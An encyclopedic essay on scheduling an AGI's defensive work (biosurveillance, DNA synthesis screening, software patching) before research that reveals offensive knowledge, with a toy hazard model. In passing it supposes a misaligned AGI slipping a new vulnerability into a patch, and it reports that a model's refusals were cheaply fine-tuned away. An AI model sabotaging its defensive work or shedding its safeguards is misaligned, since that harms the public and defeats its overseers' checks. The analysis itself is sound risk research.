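# Ordering defensive AI tasks before tasks that reveal offensive knowledge

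## What does it mean to give an AI its defensive tasks first?

Defence-first task ordering is a proposal for scheduling the work of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most intellectual work at or above the level of skilled people. The system's operators would have it work on protection against large-scale attacks before giving it research whose results could help someone carry out such an attack. The proposal comes from a broader idea in the study of technological risk, that societies should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones.

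Suppose a developer has five jobs for an AGI. The first is biosurveillance, the continuous testing of people, wastewater or air to catch outbreaks early. The second is synthesis screening, which means checking orders for made-to-order DNA, and the customers who place them, before a company makes the DNA. The third is patching a backlog of flawed software. The last two are open-ended: general research in biology and general research in computer security. The developer plans to do all five eventually but cannot start them all at once. The defence-first rule puts biosurveillance, synthesis screening and patching ahead of the two general research jobs. If the developer instead ranked the jobs by expected benefit in an ordinary year, general biology might well come first, since it could lead to treatments for a great many diseases.

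Here, a defensive task is work whose intended output makes attacks less likely to succeed or less harmful. An offence-revealing task is work whose correct output would also help someone cause large-scale harm, whatever its purpose. A task can be both, because the first definition depends on what the operator intends and the second on what the output makes possible. For example, searching a widely used program for flaws is defensive if the operator plans to fix them, but the list of flaws would also help an attacker.

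Work unrelated to weapons can also reveal offensive knowledge. In *ASI existential risk*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2025) gives the example of mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Until recently, some scientists were pursuing basic elements of mirror life out of curiosity. Many of them then joined a warning in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread unchecked and drive many species extinct. An AGI told to "do general biology" could also end up working on mirror life, even if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

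### When the true answer is the danger

The order of the five jobs matters even if an AGI is honest and obedient, because its answers can create an information hazard, a risk that arises because true information spreads. An honest account of how to make a virus spread faster is dangerous because it is correct, since an attacker who followed a false one would probably end up with a failed experiment. The danger falls mostly on people other than those who read the answer.

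Nielsen develops the point for artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system that outperforms people at virtually any intellectual task. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking one for an airborne virus that combines the worst traits of several known diseases. Training systems to refuse such requests, the usual reply, requires somebody to decide which truths are too dangerous to share, and national militaries or open-source groups may decide very differently from a company selling a consumer product. Nielsen thinks there is a deeper difficulty. People want systems that find out how the world works because that knowledge brings enormous benefits, but a system good at this will also discover closely related truths that are dangerous. He calls deep understanding of reality "intrinsically dual use". Quantum mechanics, for example, helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular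 biology and materials science, but also nuclear weapons, and Nielsen thinks there was no way to get only the benefits.

An earlier essay by Nielsen (2024), *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, describes how such a possibility can stay hidden until the science exists. The Hiroshima bomb worked by bringing together two inert bodies of material, each small enough for one person to carry. Recognizing that this could destroy a city required knowledge of relativity, particle physics and the exponential growth of a chain reaction. Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer of the day and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen worries that further understanding will uncover "recipes for ruin", simple, inexpensive instructions that a small group with ordinary resources could follow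 to do catastrophic damage.

Nobody knows of such a recipe today. Nielsen thinks people or machines will probably find some, but he says this judgement depends heavily on a person's training, with physicists and chemists more inclined to it than economists. The case for ordering an AGI's tasks requires only that some useful research yields results that would help attackers, and that defences could make those results less useful to them. The history of nuclear physics is good evidence that such research exists. Nielsen's discussion suggests that defences would work against some dangers but not others. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do nothing to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous in a world that built an effective missile shield before many countries had them. No defence built beforehand would work against certain other recipes. His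 extreme example is a cheap method of making a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers implausible. If such knowledge exists, the only protection is never to do the research that leads to it, because doing the defensive tasks first would not help.

A developer who is unsure whether the AGI is aligned, meaning that it pursues what its operators intend, has another reason to assign defensive tasks first. An AGI that has completed a virology research programme has the results even if no one else reads them, whereas patched software and early detection of outbreaks offer some protection against a hostile AGI as well as hostile people. However, this ordering protects less against a misaligned AGI than against human misuse, because an AGI that can do dangerous research on request has that ability before anyone asks. The developer must also check the AGI's defensive work, since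 a misaligned AGI could introduce a new vulnerability in a patch that fixes an old one.

Nielsen takes most seriously the objection that humanity has usually dealt with dangerous inventions as they came, and will do so again by controlling synthesis equipment, screening genetic sequences and using the police and intelligence services, with advanced AI to help. He agrees that this will work well in the short term, but doubts that institutions can keep adapting if capabilities improve very quickly. Many of these remedies are defensive tasks. A defence-first queue is an attempt to do them deliberately and early, rather than as the need arises.

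### From technologies to applications

In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg suggests that the earliest attempt to favor defense over offense may have been in China's Warring States era. Followers of the philosopher Mo Zi developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical.

The modern form of this idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom thought bans were weak because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, and a single breach of a ban on something like a self-replicating weapon could cause an existential disaster. He argued that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps "the sequence in which feasible technologies are developed and implemented". He called for "differential technological development",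 which means holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In nanotechnology, he argued that defence systems should be in place before many independent powers acquire offensive capabilities, because a secret that many share is extremely hard to contain. In biotechnology, he wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral and antibacterial drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

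Bostrom also counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early. He thought it would shorten the dangerous interval between the first destructive nanomachines and adequate defences against them. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, objects that this is far from obvious, because superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders. Task ordering can be read as a reply to Nielsen. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats superintelligence as one more item in the sequence of inventions, but once a system like that exists, its operators can try to make it help defenders more than attackers by choosing what it works on.

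Twenty years later, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators. When they announced the paper, they described it as the first academic article, to their knowledge, to set out the principle comprehensively. Their model case is climate policy, where governments have promoted low-emission technologies to limit the damage from older ones. They distinguish several kinds of protective technology, which Sandberg's chapter illustrates. A safety technology modifies the dangerous thing, as locks on nuclear weapons do. A defensive technology, such as a seat belt, reduces the harm without changing the dangerous thing. A substitute delivers the same benefit at lower risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

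The principle requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are "sometimes viable", a modest finding that fits the evidence. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) also argued that reordering can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. This matters for an AGI developer, who would be starting when much dangerous knowledge is already in circulation. The peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

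A more popular strand began in late 2023, when Vitalik Buterin, cofounder of the Ethereum blockchain, published an essay called "My techno-optimism". Fortune (2023) described it as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) summed up its philosophy as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology while favouring technologies that improve the ability to defend. People often shorten this to defensive acceleration, or def/acc. The shorter name drops "decentralized and democratic", which are hard to reconcile with a scheme in which one company decides what the world's most capable AI does next.

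In 2025 several writers applied the idea to uses of AI. *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, propose "differential application development", which means speeding up applications that reduce risk without trying to change the underlying AI technology. Forethought focuses mainly on speeding up good applications and much less on slowing down bad ones, because anyone can start building a useful tool without permission, while a developer who holds back an innovation may find that a competitor develops it instead. However, speeding up a good application may change little if markets, or cheaper automation a year or two later, would produce the same tool anyway. Forethought answers that even a brief lead can be worth having if it comes at a crucial time.

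In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (2025), the biosecurity writer Richard Moulange disputes Bostrom's view that developments which advance attack and defence equally are, at least in most hands, "neutral" for security. Moulange's example is protein design, which can yield both proteins that inhibit disease and proteins that worsen it. A pathogen copies itself and spreads, while somebody has to manufacture and distribute every dose of a vaccine, so an equal improvement on both sides leaves the attacker better off. If Moulange is right, an AGI operator should not treat general biology as "neutral" and run it whenever there is spare capacity. Moulange prefers tools that favour the defender over the attacker, such as methods for tracing an engineered organism to the laboratory that made it, and wants defenders to have the newest AI capabilities before others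 do.

### One operator and one queue

All these proposals concern what a society or an industry develops. Ordering the tasks of a single AGI is a narrower problem and in some respects an easier one. Sandberg reviews past attempts to restrict technologies, from margarine and encryption to blinding lasers, and finds that none worked completely. Restrictions tended to succeed where the technology needed large, expensive and visible infrastructure, where few people wanted it, or where a single party could make and enforce the decision. They tended to fail where many parties were involved and the incentives were strong. A developer with the only AGI is a single decision-maker almost by definition, and can leave security research until last without a treaty. It can therefore hold back dangerous work, which is the half of Bostrom's proposal that Forethought considers less promising. Demand for the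 postponed work would still be high, since general biology is worth a great deal to patients and shareholders, and the developer's advantage lasts only until somebody else has a comparable system.

The timescale is also shorter for an AGI. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan and Apollo projects brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. An AGI might finish one of its tasks in weeks, so an operator could put a defence first and delay everything else only briefly. Shorter timescales should also make prediction less difficult, because judging one piece of work that is about to run is easier than predicting the uses of a whole field over twenty years. In the 1960s, for example, Soviet censors saw no military value in Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar and let him publish it, but American engineers later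 used it in designing the stealth bomber. Moulange cites Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, who recommends asking in advance how long a rival state or a well-funded terrorist group would need to turn the work into a weapon. An operator could ask this about each task in the queue, though open-ended research may still produce results nobody predicted.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that human and institutional responses to AI may not speed up along with AI. An AGI could write excellent screening software in two weeks, but DNA companies would still have to install it. The order in which an AGI finishes its tasks therefore doesn't reliably predict the order in which the results are put to use.

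The largest difference is that the same system can do both kinds of work. When a government funds vaccines but not weapons research, the laboratories it doesn't fund never learn to make weapons. An AGI good enough to patch software already has most of the skills it needs to attack software. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a study of how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, finds significant overlap between defensive and offensive capabilities. Automated penetration testing, in which a program tries to break into a system to find its weak points, can help either side. Bostrom hoped to have defences in place before offensive capabilities became widely available, but a developer with an AGI has an offensive capability from the first day, and the order of tasks determines only how the developer uses it. Someone who steals the system or builds another doesn't have to follow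 that order. Refusals built into a copy would offer only weak protection. Nielsen reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be far more helpful with pandemic agents.

The value of the proposal therefore depends on whether defenders can deploy a defence before harmful uses spread. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* treats this as an open question for AI research in general, where a capability serves both attackers and defenders. An operator can guarantee that the defensive task runs first, and the defence can still come too late if attackers get the same knowledge elsewhere or if nobody installs it in time.

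The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offence, sometimes in unpredictable ways, and gives tools for finding software vulnerabilities as an example. If the patching job in the developer's queue also produces a catalogue of working attacks, running it first releases some of the knowledge that the order is meant to hold back.

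## Why would the order matter if every task is done in the end?

If each of the developer's five jobs takes the AGI half a year, the developer will have the same five results after two and a half years, whatever the order. The order still matters because people have to live through those years, and through the further time that the defences take to spread, and a vaccine can't help someone who died before it arrived.

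The order can change the exposure window, the time during which offensive knowledge is available but the matching defence is not yet in use. The length of this window depends on when the AGI finishes each task and on the adoption lag, the time from when a defence exists until it is used widely enough to protect people.

### Small leads and path dependence

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue that a small speed-up can decide which of two capabilities arrives first. They think deliberate effort might speed up an obviously profitable application by only weeks or months, since markets would soon produce many such tools anyway, but might speed up one with little commercial appeal by many months or even years. Gains of that size would hardly matter in a slow-moving field, but when AI is improving quickly, they could be enough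 for a risk-reducing capability to arrive before the risk-creating capability it counters. For example, suppose AI systems will be able to design dangerous pathogens in July, and screening software that can recognise such designs is due in October. Speeding up the software by four months would make it available a month before AI systems can design the pathogens, instead of three months after.

They also say developers can get such a speed-up by collecting specialised training data, building tools around existing models, or preparing institutions to adopt an application as soon as it works. Developers can also redirect computing power, which is the method closest to task ordering. As AI takes over research, decisions about computing power will increasingly determine how fast each field advances, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt want company leaders and governments to make sure crucial applications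 are among the first to receive large amounts of automated research. A defence-first queue would do this within a single company.

Forethought warns in its appendices that early work may become irrelevant if AI systems change too much, as deep learning made older translation software obsolete. Among other things, it suggests investing in work that AI will be slow to automate because the work needs human input or experiments that run at biological speed. An AGI's operator could apply the same reasoning to the order of defensive tasks. For example, a surveillance programme that needs a year of wastewater samples should start immediately, before screening software that the AGI could write in a week.

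*Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues more broadly that AI progress is path-dependent, meaning that where and in what order people build capabilities can matter as much as which ones they build. One reason is that today's leading models have a very wide range of possible uses, good and bad. Another is that offensive and defensive uses often come in pairs, and whichever comes first could affect whether the danger ever materialises. A third is that AI improves fastest where training data is plentiful and little slow physical work is needed. A funder who changes those starting conditions, for instance by releasing a useful dataset, might therefore reverse the order in which an attack and its defence appear.

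"Path-dependent" can mean that two routes lead to the same place but one is more dangerous on the way (the weak sense), or that the routes lead to different places (the strong sense). One of Fist and colleagues' historical examples is a fairly clear case of the strong sense, although it has nothing to do with weapons. Somebody was going to sequence the human genome, but the United States government sped up the work through the publicly funded Human Genome Project, partly because it saw the drawbacks of letting private companies patent genetic sequences. The resulting public data helped to prevent broad patents on raw sequences. If companies had finished first, the sequence would have been the same, but they might have owned much more of it.

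A later essay, Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), applies the strong sense to AI as a whole. Early changes affect who has power, how people think about AI and what tools they have, which all influence how later changes go. For example, if AI first improves how people find information and make decisions, they could understand their situation much better by the time more dangerous systems arrive. The essay suggests that the order "might be pretty malleable", but it expresses more confidence that sequence is an important question than in any of its tentative answers. The same mechanism would operate on a smaller scale for an AGI with a queue of tasks. An operator who already has a good surveillance system will know more about which biological threats are circulating when deciding how much of general biology to allow.

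These arguments show that order could matter, but not how much a particular reordering would help. They also mostly concern when a capability arrives, whereas a defence protects people only once it is in use. Fist and colleagues in effect make the right policy depend on the length of this delay. They think speeding up defences may be enough in cybersecurity, where defenders could deploy automated tools quickly. In parts of biosecurity, they expect deployment to be slow relative to the worst pandemics, and conclude that some dangerous capabilities probably need restricting as well.

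### Risks that accumulate and risks that come at once

Whether it helps to delay something dangerous depends on how the risk relates to time. *State vs. step risk*, an encyclopedic entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Bostrom with distinguishing two kinds of risk. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and grows with the time spent in it. For example, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because there is an extra year in which it could happen. A step risk comes from moving from one condition to another, and the total risk generally doesn't depend on how long the move takes. The entry names the development of AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

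Research that reveals offensive knowledge involves both a step and a state. Finishing the research is a step because once someone has recorded a method for making a virus more transmissible, nobody can reliably make it unknown again. The step itself carries some dangers, such as an accident in the experiments that confirm the method. Afterwards, the world is in a new state in which an attacker might obtain the method and use it, and this risk accumulates each month until a defence is in place.

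Doing the defensive tasks first can reduce both risks. It reduces the state risk by shortening the time that people spend exposed, and the step risk by having protections working before the step is taken. A surveillance network could catch a laboratory leak early whether the research behind it had taken a week or a year, but only if the network was already running.

A scenario in Bostrom's 2002 paper shows how strict this requirement can be. One laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a large range of structures atom by atom. Other laboratories will soon have assemblers too, and it is already clear that destructive self-replicating machines will be much easier to build than a defence against them. Bostrom concludes that countries would have to stop the technology from spreading, by force if persuasion failed, until reliable countermeasures had been deployed. He thought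 the limits on using assemblers could be temporary, but a finished design for the countermeasures would not be enough to lift them.

Waiting also prolongs exposure to other state risks. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises a minimal model of this trade-off that Binder published in 2021. Binder compares the background risk of waiting with the one-off risk of launching a superintelligence, and finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. Suppose another year of safety work would raise the chance of a successful launch from 90% to 91%, a proportional gain of about 1.1%. If the background risk is 0.5% a year, it is better to keep waiting until another year would gain less than 0.5%.

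In Bostrom's model, which counts only the interests of people alive today, both very fast and very slow safety progress favour an early launch of superintelligence. If progress is very fast, a short wait is enough, and if it is very slow, waiting achieves little while people go on dying of other causes. The longest waits come at intermediate rates of progress. Something similar should hold for an operator who is waiting for the world to adopt a defence. A defence that spreads in weeks requires almost no wait, and waiting for one that nobody will ever install is pointless.

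### A small model

The model below is an original illustration and does not come from the literature. Its inputs are round numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

An AGI has one defensive task and one offence-revealing task, and needs half a year for each. When it finishes the offence-revealing task, attackers gain knowledge that creates a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year (the hazard, *h*). The defensive task produces a defence against attacks that use this knowledge. People adopt the defence three years after the AGI finishes the task (the adoption lag, *L*), and it then removes a share *e* of the hazard. With *e* = 0.9, the remaining hazard is 0.2% a year. The comparison between schedules uses the total hazard over the ten years after the offensive knowledge appears.

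If the AGI does the offence-revealing task first, the knowledge appears after half a year. The AGI finishes the defence at the end of year one, and the defence comes into use three years later, at the end of year four. The world is exposed for three and a half years at 2% a year, which adds 7.0%. The other six and a half years at 0.2% a year add 1.3%, for a total of 8.3%.

If the AGI does the defensive task first and goes straight on to the other, the knowledge appears after one year and the defence is in use after three and a half. The exposure window is now two and a half years, which contributes 5.0%. The remaining seven and a half years contribute 1.5%, so the total is 6.5%.

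Alternatively, the operator can do the defensive task first and then delay the research by two and a half years, so that the research finishes just as the defence comes into use. This leaves no exposure window, and ten years at 0.2% a year add up to 2.0%.

| Schedule | Exposure window, *L* = 3 years | Ten-year hazard | Exposure window, *L* = 3 months | Ten-year hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offence first | 3.5 years | 8.3% | 9 months | 3.35% |
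| Defence first, no wait | 2.5 years | 6.5% | none | 2.0% |
| Defence first, wait for adoption | none | 2.0% | none (no wait needed) | 2.0% |

These totals are sums of yearly chances, so they slightly overstate the probability of at least one attack. With compounding, the 8.3% becomes about 8.0%. The totals also count only from when the knowledge appears, which leaves out the years of safety that a delay provides beforehand. The waiting schedule's total would be only 1.3% over the ten years from the start of the AGI's work.

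For an exposure window of *W* years, up to ten, the total is

*h* × *W* + (1 − *e*) × *h* × (10 − *W*).

Each additional year of exposure therefore adds *e* × *h*, which is 1.8 percentage points here. Swapping the two tasks accounts for 1.8 points of the improvement from 8.3% to 2.0%. Waiting for adoption accounts for the other 4.5 points, so most of the gain comes from the wait when adoption is slow.

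Putting the defensive task first makes the defence ready earlier by the length of the other task, and delays the knowledge by the length of the defensive task. The swap therefore shortens the exposure window by at most the combined length of the two tasks, which is one year in this example. A faster AGI lowers this limit because each task takes less time. If each task takes two weeks and adoption still takes three years, putting the defence first reduces the total only from about 7.5% to 7.3%, so a developer could follow a defence-first rule exactly and achieve almost nothing.

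If adoption takes only three months, the defence is already in use when the AGI finishes the second task. The order alone then reduces the total from 3.35% to 2.0%, and no further delay is needed. Fist and colleagues' contrast between cybersecurity and biosecurity has the same structure, although real adoption lags vary widely within both fields.

If the yearly hazard is constant, as the model assumes, each month cut from the exposure window is worth 0.15 points, whether it shortens the window from forty months to thirty-nine or closes it altogether. Once the window is closed, a further lead gains nothing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt's small speed-ups would therefore be worth having even where they fail to reverse the order. Reversing the order would matter much more if an attacker had everything else ready and was waiting only for the missing knowledge. Most of the hazard would then fall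 in the first weeks, so having the defence in use just before the knowledge appears would be far better than having it just after.

An operator can also shorten the adoption lag. Cutting it from three years to eighteen months would reduce the total for the defence-first order without waiting from 6.5% to 3.8%, and no research would have to be postponed. Much of the work needed to shorten the lag can happen before the defence exists. Fist and colleagues expect slow government purchasing to hold up the automated rewriting of software for critical infrastructure, and point out that officials could deal with this now. They prefer that to paying for the rewriting too early, because mathematically proving that all such software is secure would be extremely expensive today but could suddenly become affordable.

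The AGI could spend the wait on other defensive jobs or on research with no bearing on weapons, so a long queue of such work provides some of the delay without leaving the AGI idle.

### How realistic are the numbers?

Nobody has measured the hazard that a piece of offensive knowledge creates, but experts have made forecasts for a related case. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 top generalist forecasters, who estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% assuming AI had enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when the experts also assumed that AI companies kept their leading models proprietary and protected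 them against attempts to bypass their refusals, and that the law required DNA synthesis companies to screen customers and orders.

In the model's terms, AI assistance adds a hazard of 0.95 percentage points a year, and the measures remove 0.85 points, about nine-tenths of it. The value of 0.9 for *e* is therefore close to what these experts expected, but the 2% for *h* is about twice the value implied by their figures. Because the model's totals are proportional to *h*, using 0.95% instead of 2% would lower them to about 3.9% for offence first, 3.1% for defence first and 1.0% with a wait for adoption.

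This support is weaker than the match suggests. The nine-tenths figure is for a package of measures, and half of that package is restrictions on AI systems, which would not count as a defence in the model. DNA screening alone might remove less. If *e* were only 0.5, with *h* back at 2%, the ten-year total would be 13.5% for offence first and 10% even after a full wait, so a weaker defence leaves more danger and also makes the order matter less. The experts were also asked to imagine the measures already in force, so their answers can't be used to estimate the adoption lag.

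Most of the experts surveyed thought no AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments until after 2030. But when the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio ran the test, OpenAI's o3 model had already reached that level by April 2025. A planner who relied on the experts' forecasts to decide when to start on defences would have been more than five years late.

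### When the defence reveals part of the attack

The model so far does not include offensive insight, the knowledge useful to an attacker that a defensive task can produce. Let *q* be the share of the full hazard that the defensive task releases when the AGI finishes it. Upgrading the ventilation in public buildings would have a *q* of almost zero. Listing unpatched flaws in widely used software could have a *q* close to one if the list leaked. The operator can lower *q* by restricting the list to the people who have to fix the flaws.

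With *q* = 0.3, the defensive task creates a hazard of 0.6% a year from the day the AGI finishes it. If adoption takes three years and the operator holds back the offence-revealing task until then, the leaked knowledge adds 3 × 0.6%, or 1.8 percentage points, raising the waiting schedule's total from 2.0% to 3.8%. That cancels more than a quarter of the policy's benefit, but the schedule is still much safer than offence first, at 8.3%. It is also safer than defence first without a wait. That total rises only slightly, to 6.8%, because the leak has just half a year to do damage before the full knowledge appears.

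A defensive task that reveals enough offensive knowledge is not worth doing at all. To find that threshold, let *b* be the yearly hazard if the AGI never did the task. This includes the hazard from attackers who already have the knowledge and from others who will find it independently. If the developer is certain to run the dangerous research eventually, *b* also includes the hazard from that research, starting on the date it would begin.

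For simplicity, take *b* as constant and count ten years from the completion of the defensive task. The defence does nothing for the first *L* years and then removes a share *e* of the existing threat, so it saves *e* × *b* × (10 − *L*). The leaked knowledge does its full damage for *L* years, after which the defence reduces that too. The defensive task makes things worse when

*q* × *h* × [*L* + (1 − *e*) × (10 − *L*)] > *e* × *b* × (10 − *L*).

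The left side is the hazard the task adds, and the right side is the reduction in the existing threat. With *q* = 0.3 and a three-year lag, the leak adds 2.2 points of risk over the decade, and the task is worth doing only if the existing threat is above about 0.35% a year. With a three-month lag, an existing threat of 0.08% a year is enough, because the leaked knowledge is soon nearly useless. Slow adoption weakens the case for a defence that reveals offensive knowledge, because people wait longer for the benefit and attackers have longer to exploit the leak.

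The Forecasting Research Institute's figures again allow a rough check. If *h* is 0.95% and the existing threat is the experts' baseline of 0.3%, then a defence with *q* = 0.3 and a three-year lag would add about 1.1 points of risk and remove about 1.9, so it would be worth doing. This assumes that the defence works as well against the existing threat as against the new one. The forecasts don't support that assumption, since the median stayed slightly above the baseline even with all the measures in place. If the defence removed less than about half of the existing threat, it would no longer be worth doing.

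The condition is hardest to meet for attacks that nobody else is likely to discover. For these attacks, *b* is close to zero, and an AGI that invents one to defend against it may create most of the danger itself. The condition is easiest to meet for flaws that criminals are already exploiting, because the existing threat is large and the fix reveals little that they don't know.

### Rivals, delayed benefits and defences that wear out

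The model includes only one developer. If a rival published the same offensive knowledge one year after the AGI started work, an operator who was waiting for adoption would get the same 6.5% as one who hadn't waited, and would have postponed the research without any benefit.

It also leaves out the harm of postponing research. Fist and colleagues cite an estimate that a short list of achievable medical technologies, including better vaccines for malaria and tuberculosis, would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. A full comparison would weigh the deaths from such delays against the 4.5 points of hazard that the wait removes, and the result would depend on how many people a catastrophic attack would kill.

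Finally, an adopted defence in the model keeps working at full strength for ten years. Real defences weaken as people replace old software with new, flawed software, or as attackers learn to evade a screening system. Suppose a defence's effect decays continuously at a rate of 20% per year and nobody renews it. The ten-year total is then about 13.8% for offence first and 12.8% for defence first with a full wait, so the advantage of defence first shrinks from 6.3 percentage points to one. A developer who finished the defensive tasks and never returned to them would gain little from having done them first. To preserve more of the advantage, the developer would have to keep maintaining the defences alongside the research.

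## Which tasks count as defensive?

To run defensive tasks before others, a developer has to decide which tasks count as defensive. Biosurveillance, synthesis screening and patching are the usual examples, but each includes steps that an attacker could learn from.

### Biosurveillance

Most disease tests look for a particular pathogen. For instance, a polymerase chain reaction (PCR) test uses short probes that bind only to one pathogen's genome, so it often misses a new one. Grimm recommends metagenomic sequencing instead in *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*. A laboratory breaks up all the DNA and RNA in a sample, reads the fragments and compares them with the genomes of known organisms. Analysts can then study the fragments that don't match any of those genomes.

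SecureBio and its partners already run such a system on American wastewater. According to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*, by October 2025 they were processing samples from twenty cities and typically sequencing about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. Their software raises an alert if it finds a known dangerous pathogen, and it also flags fragments that show signs of genetic engineering. Analysts then examine the genetic material around each flagged fragment to see what it belongs to. One such flag led to a harmless engineered virus sequence from vaccine research at one of the sites.

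SecureBio also develops tools that look for growth over time. A fragment that becomes more common every week in several cities may come from a spreading pathogen, even if nobody has seen it before.

People still have to check what the software flags. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting Genetically Engineered Viruses* describes an early test in which 35 billion pairs of fragments produced 14 flags. Thirteen were false positives that reviewers could quickly dismiss, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. As the amount of data later grew, the flags threatened to overwhelm the reviewers, so SecureBio (2026) gave them to leading AI models, with a tool for searching known sequences and clear rules for judging each flag. This cut the human workload by about 80%.

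Grimm imagines a more capable AI system in which one program picks a few hundred unusual fragments out of billions and another predicts the shape of the protein each would produce. An AI agent then finds that one protein closely resembles haemagglutinin, which influenza viruses use to infect cells, although the fragment's genetic code matches no known pathogen. The agent sends the fragment to a person for urgent review.

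An AGI could do this for every sample and also invent better detection methods, but much of the delay is physical. As of March 2026, SecureBio's fastest time from collecting a sample to notifying a local health partner was seven days, in a case of measles. It now has a grant to cut the time from fourteen days to three. SecureBio's *Building a Three Day Early Warning* attributes most of the planned improvement to operational work, such as faster transport and automated laboratory preparation, and little to new research. Somebody also has to respond to the alert. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) mainly argues that early detection matters only if public health systems can act on it.

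### Synthesis screening

Someone who wants to build a virus from scratch needs its genetic sequence, which is often freely available online, and DNA to make it from. Most people would have to order the DNA from a company. The Institute for Progress's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) calls these orders the most promising place to intervene, because each one shows who the customer is and what they want.

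The company first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern. A notice in the Federal Register (2023) describes these as sequences that may contribute to disease or harm when someone puts them into a new genetic setting. The company also checks the customer's publications and employer, and whether the customer is on a sanctions list, because an Ebola fragment that is a routine purchase for a vaccine laboratory might be worrying if a stranger orders it. Older guidance from HHS, the American health department, recommends a follow-up check if either the sequence or the customer raises concerns, and contacting the government if that check doesn't resolve them. These checks don't always happen. IFP's contributors had a short Ebola fragment shipped to their shared office without being asked any questions.

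Comparing sequences is already cheap, so an AGI would help more with checking customers. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18, with accuracy at least as good as a human reviewer's. A typical order for gene-length DNA costs $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2%. An AGI could also look for dangerous sequences that a customer has split into innocent-looking pieces and ordered from several companies. *Securing the Biotechnology Frontier* (Franz, 2025) proposes a central database of orders that would make such a search possible.

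Recognising a dangerous sequence that resembles nothing in the database is harder. It requires predicting what the sequence would do in the body, and specialised AI tools have been unreliable at this. *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons* (Feldman and Feldman, 2025) tested three leading tools on thirteen pairs of proteins, each made up of a viral protein and the human protein it is known to attach to. Each tool missed between four and six pairs, and two missed the pair that lets the COVID-19 virus enter human cells. The test was small and included no harmless pairs, so it could not measure false alarms. An AGI might do much better, but it would then have knowledge that attackers also want.

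### Software patching

Suppose a program displays pictures. It reads a picture's size from the start of the file, sets aside that much memory and copies the picture in. If an attacker sends a file with more data than its stated size, the excess can overwrite neighbouring memory, and a carefully constructed file might make the computer run the attacker's instructions.

A tester can find this flaw by reading the code or by feeding the program millions of malformed files until one crashes it. The tester then has to confirm that the crash is a security problem, which often means building at least part of a working exploit. The fix may be a single line that compares the size with the amount of data before copying. After that, the tester checks that the malformed file no longer triggers the flaw and that ordinary pictures still open. Finally, the maintainers release the new version, and users have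 to install it.

An AGI could find, confirm, fix and test flaws across a huge backlog of programs. Releasing the fixes would still depend on maintainers and users. Confirming a flaw also produces a working exploit, which is the most useful thing an attacker could steal, and even the patch can point attackers to the flaw.

### Four tests

The four questions below are an original way to sort tasks, though they overlap with Matheny's question about how quickly an adversary could weaponise the work.

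1. Would the output help an attacker who obtained it?
2. Does doing the task require working out the attack?
3. How many people must adopt the result before it protects anyone?
4. Does it stop one attack or a whole class of attacks?

A task can produce dangerous knowledge even when its output is harmless. An attacker could learn very little from a dose of vaccine. But if researchers tested the vaccine against viruses they had altered to escape it, their notes would describe those viruses. An operator could release the vaccine and lock up the notes, but the AGI's records would still describe the attack. The answers to questions 1 and 2 therefore give a rough idea of *q*, the share of the full hazard that a defensive task releases.

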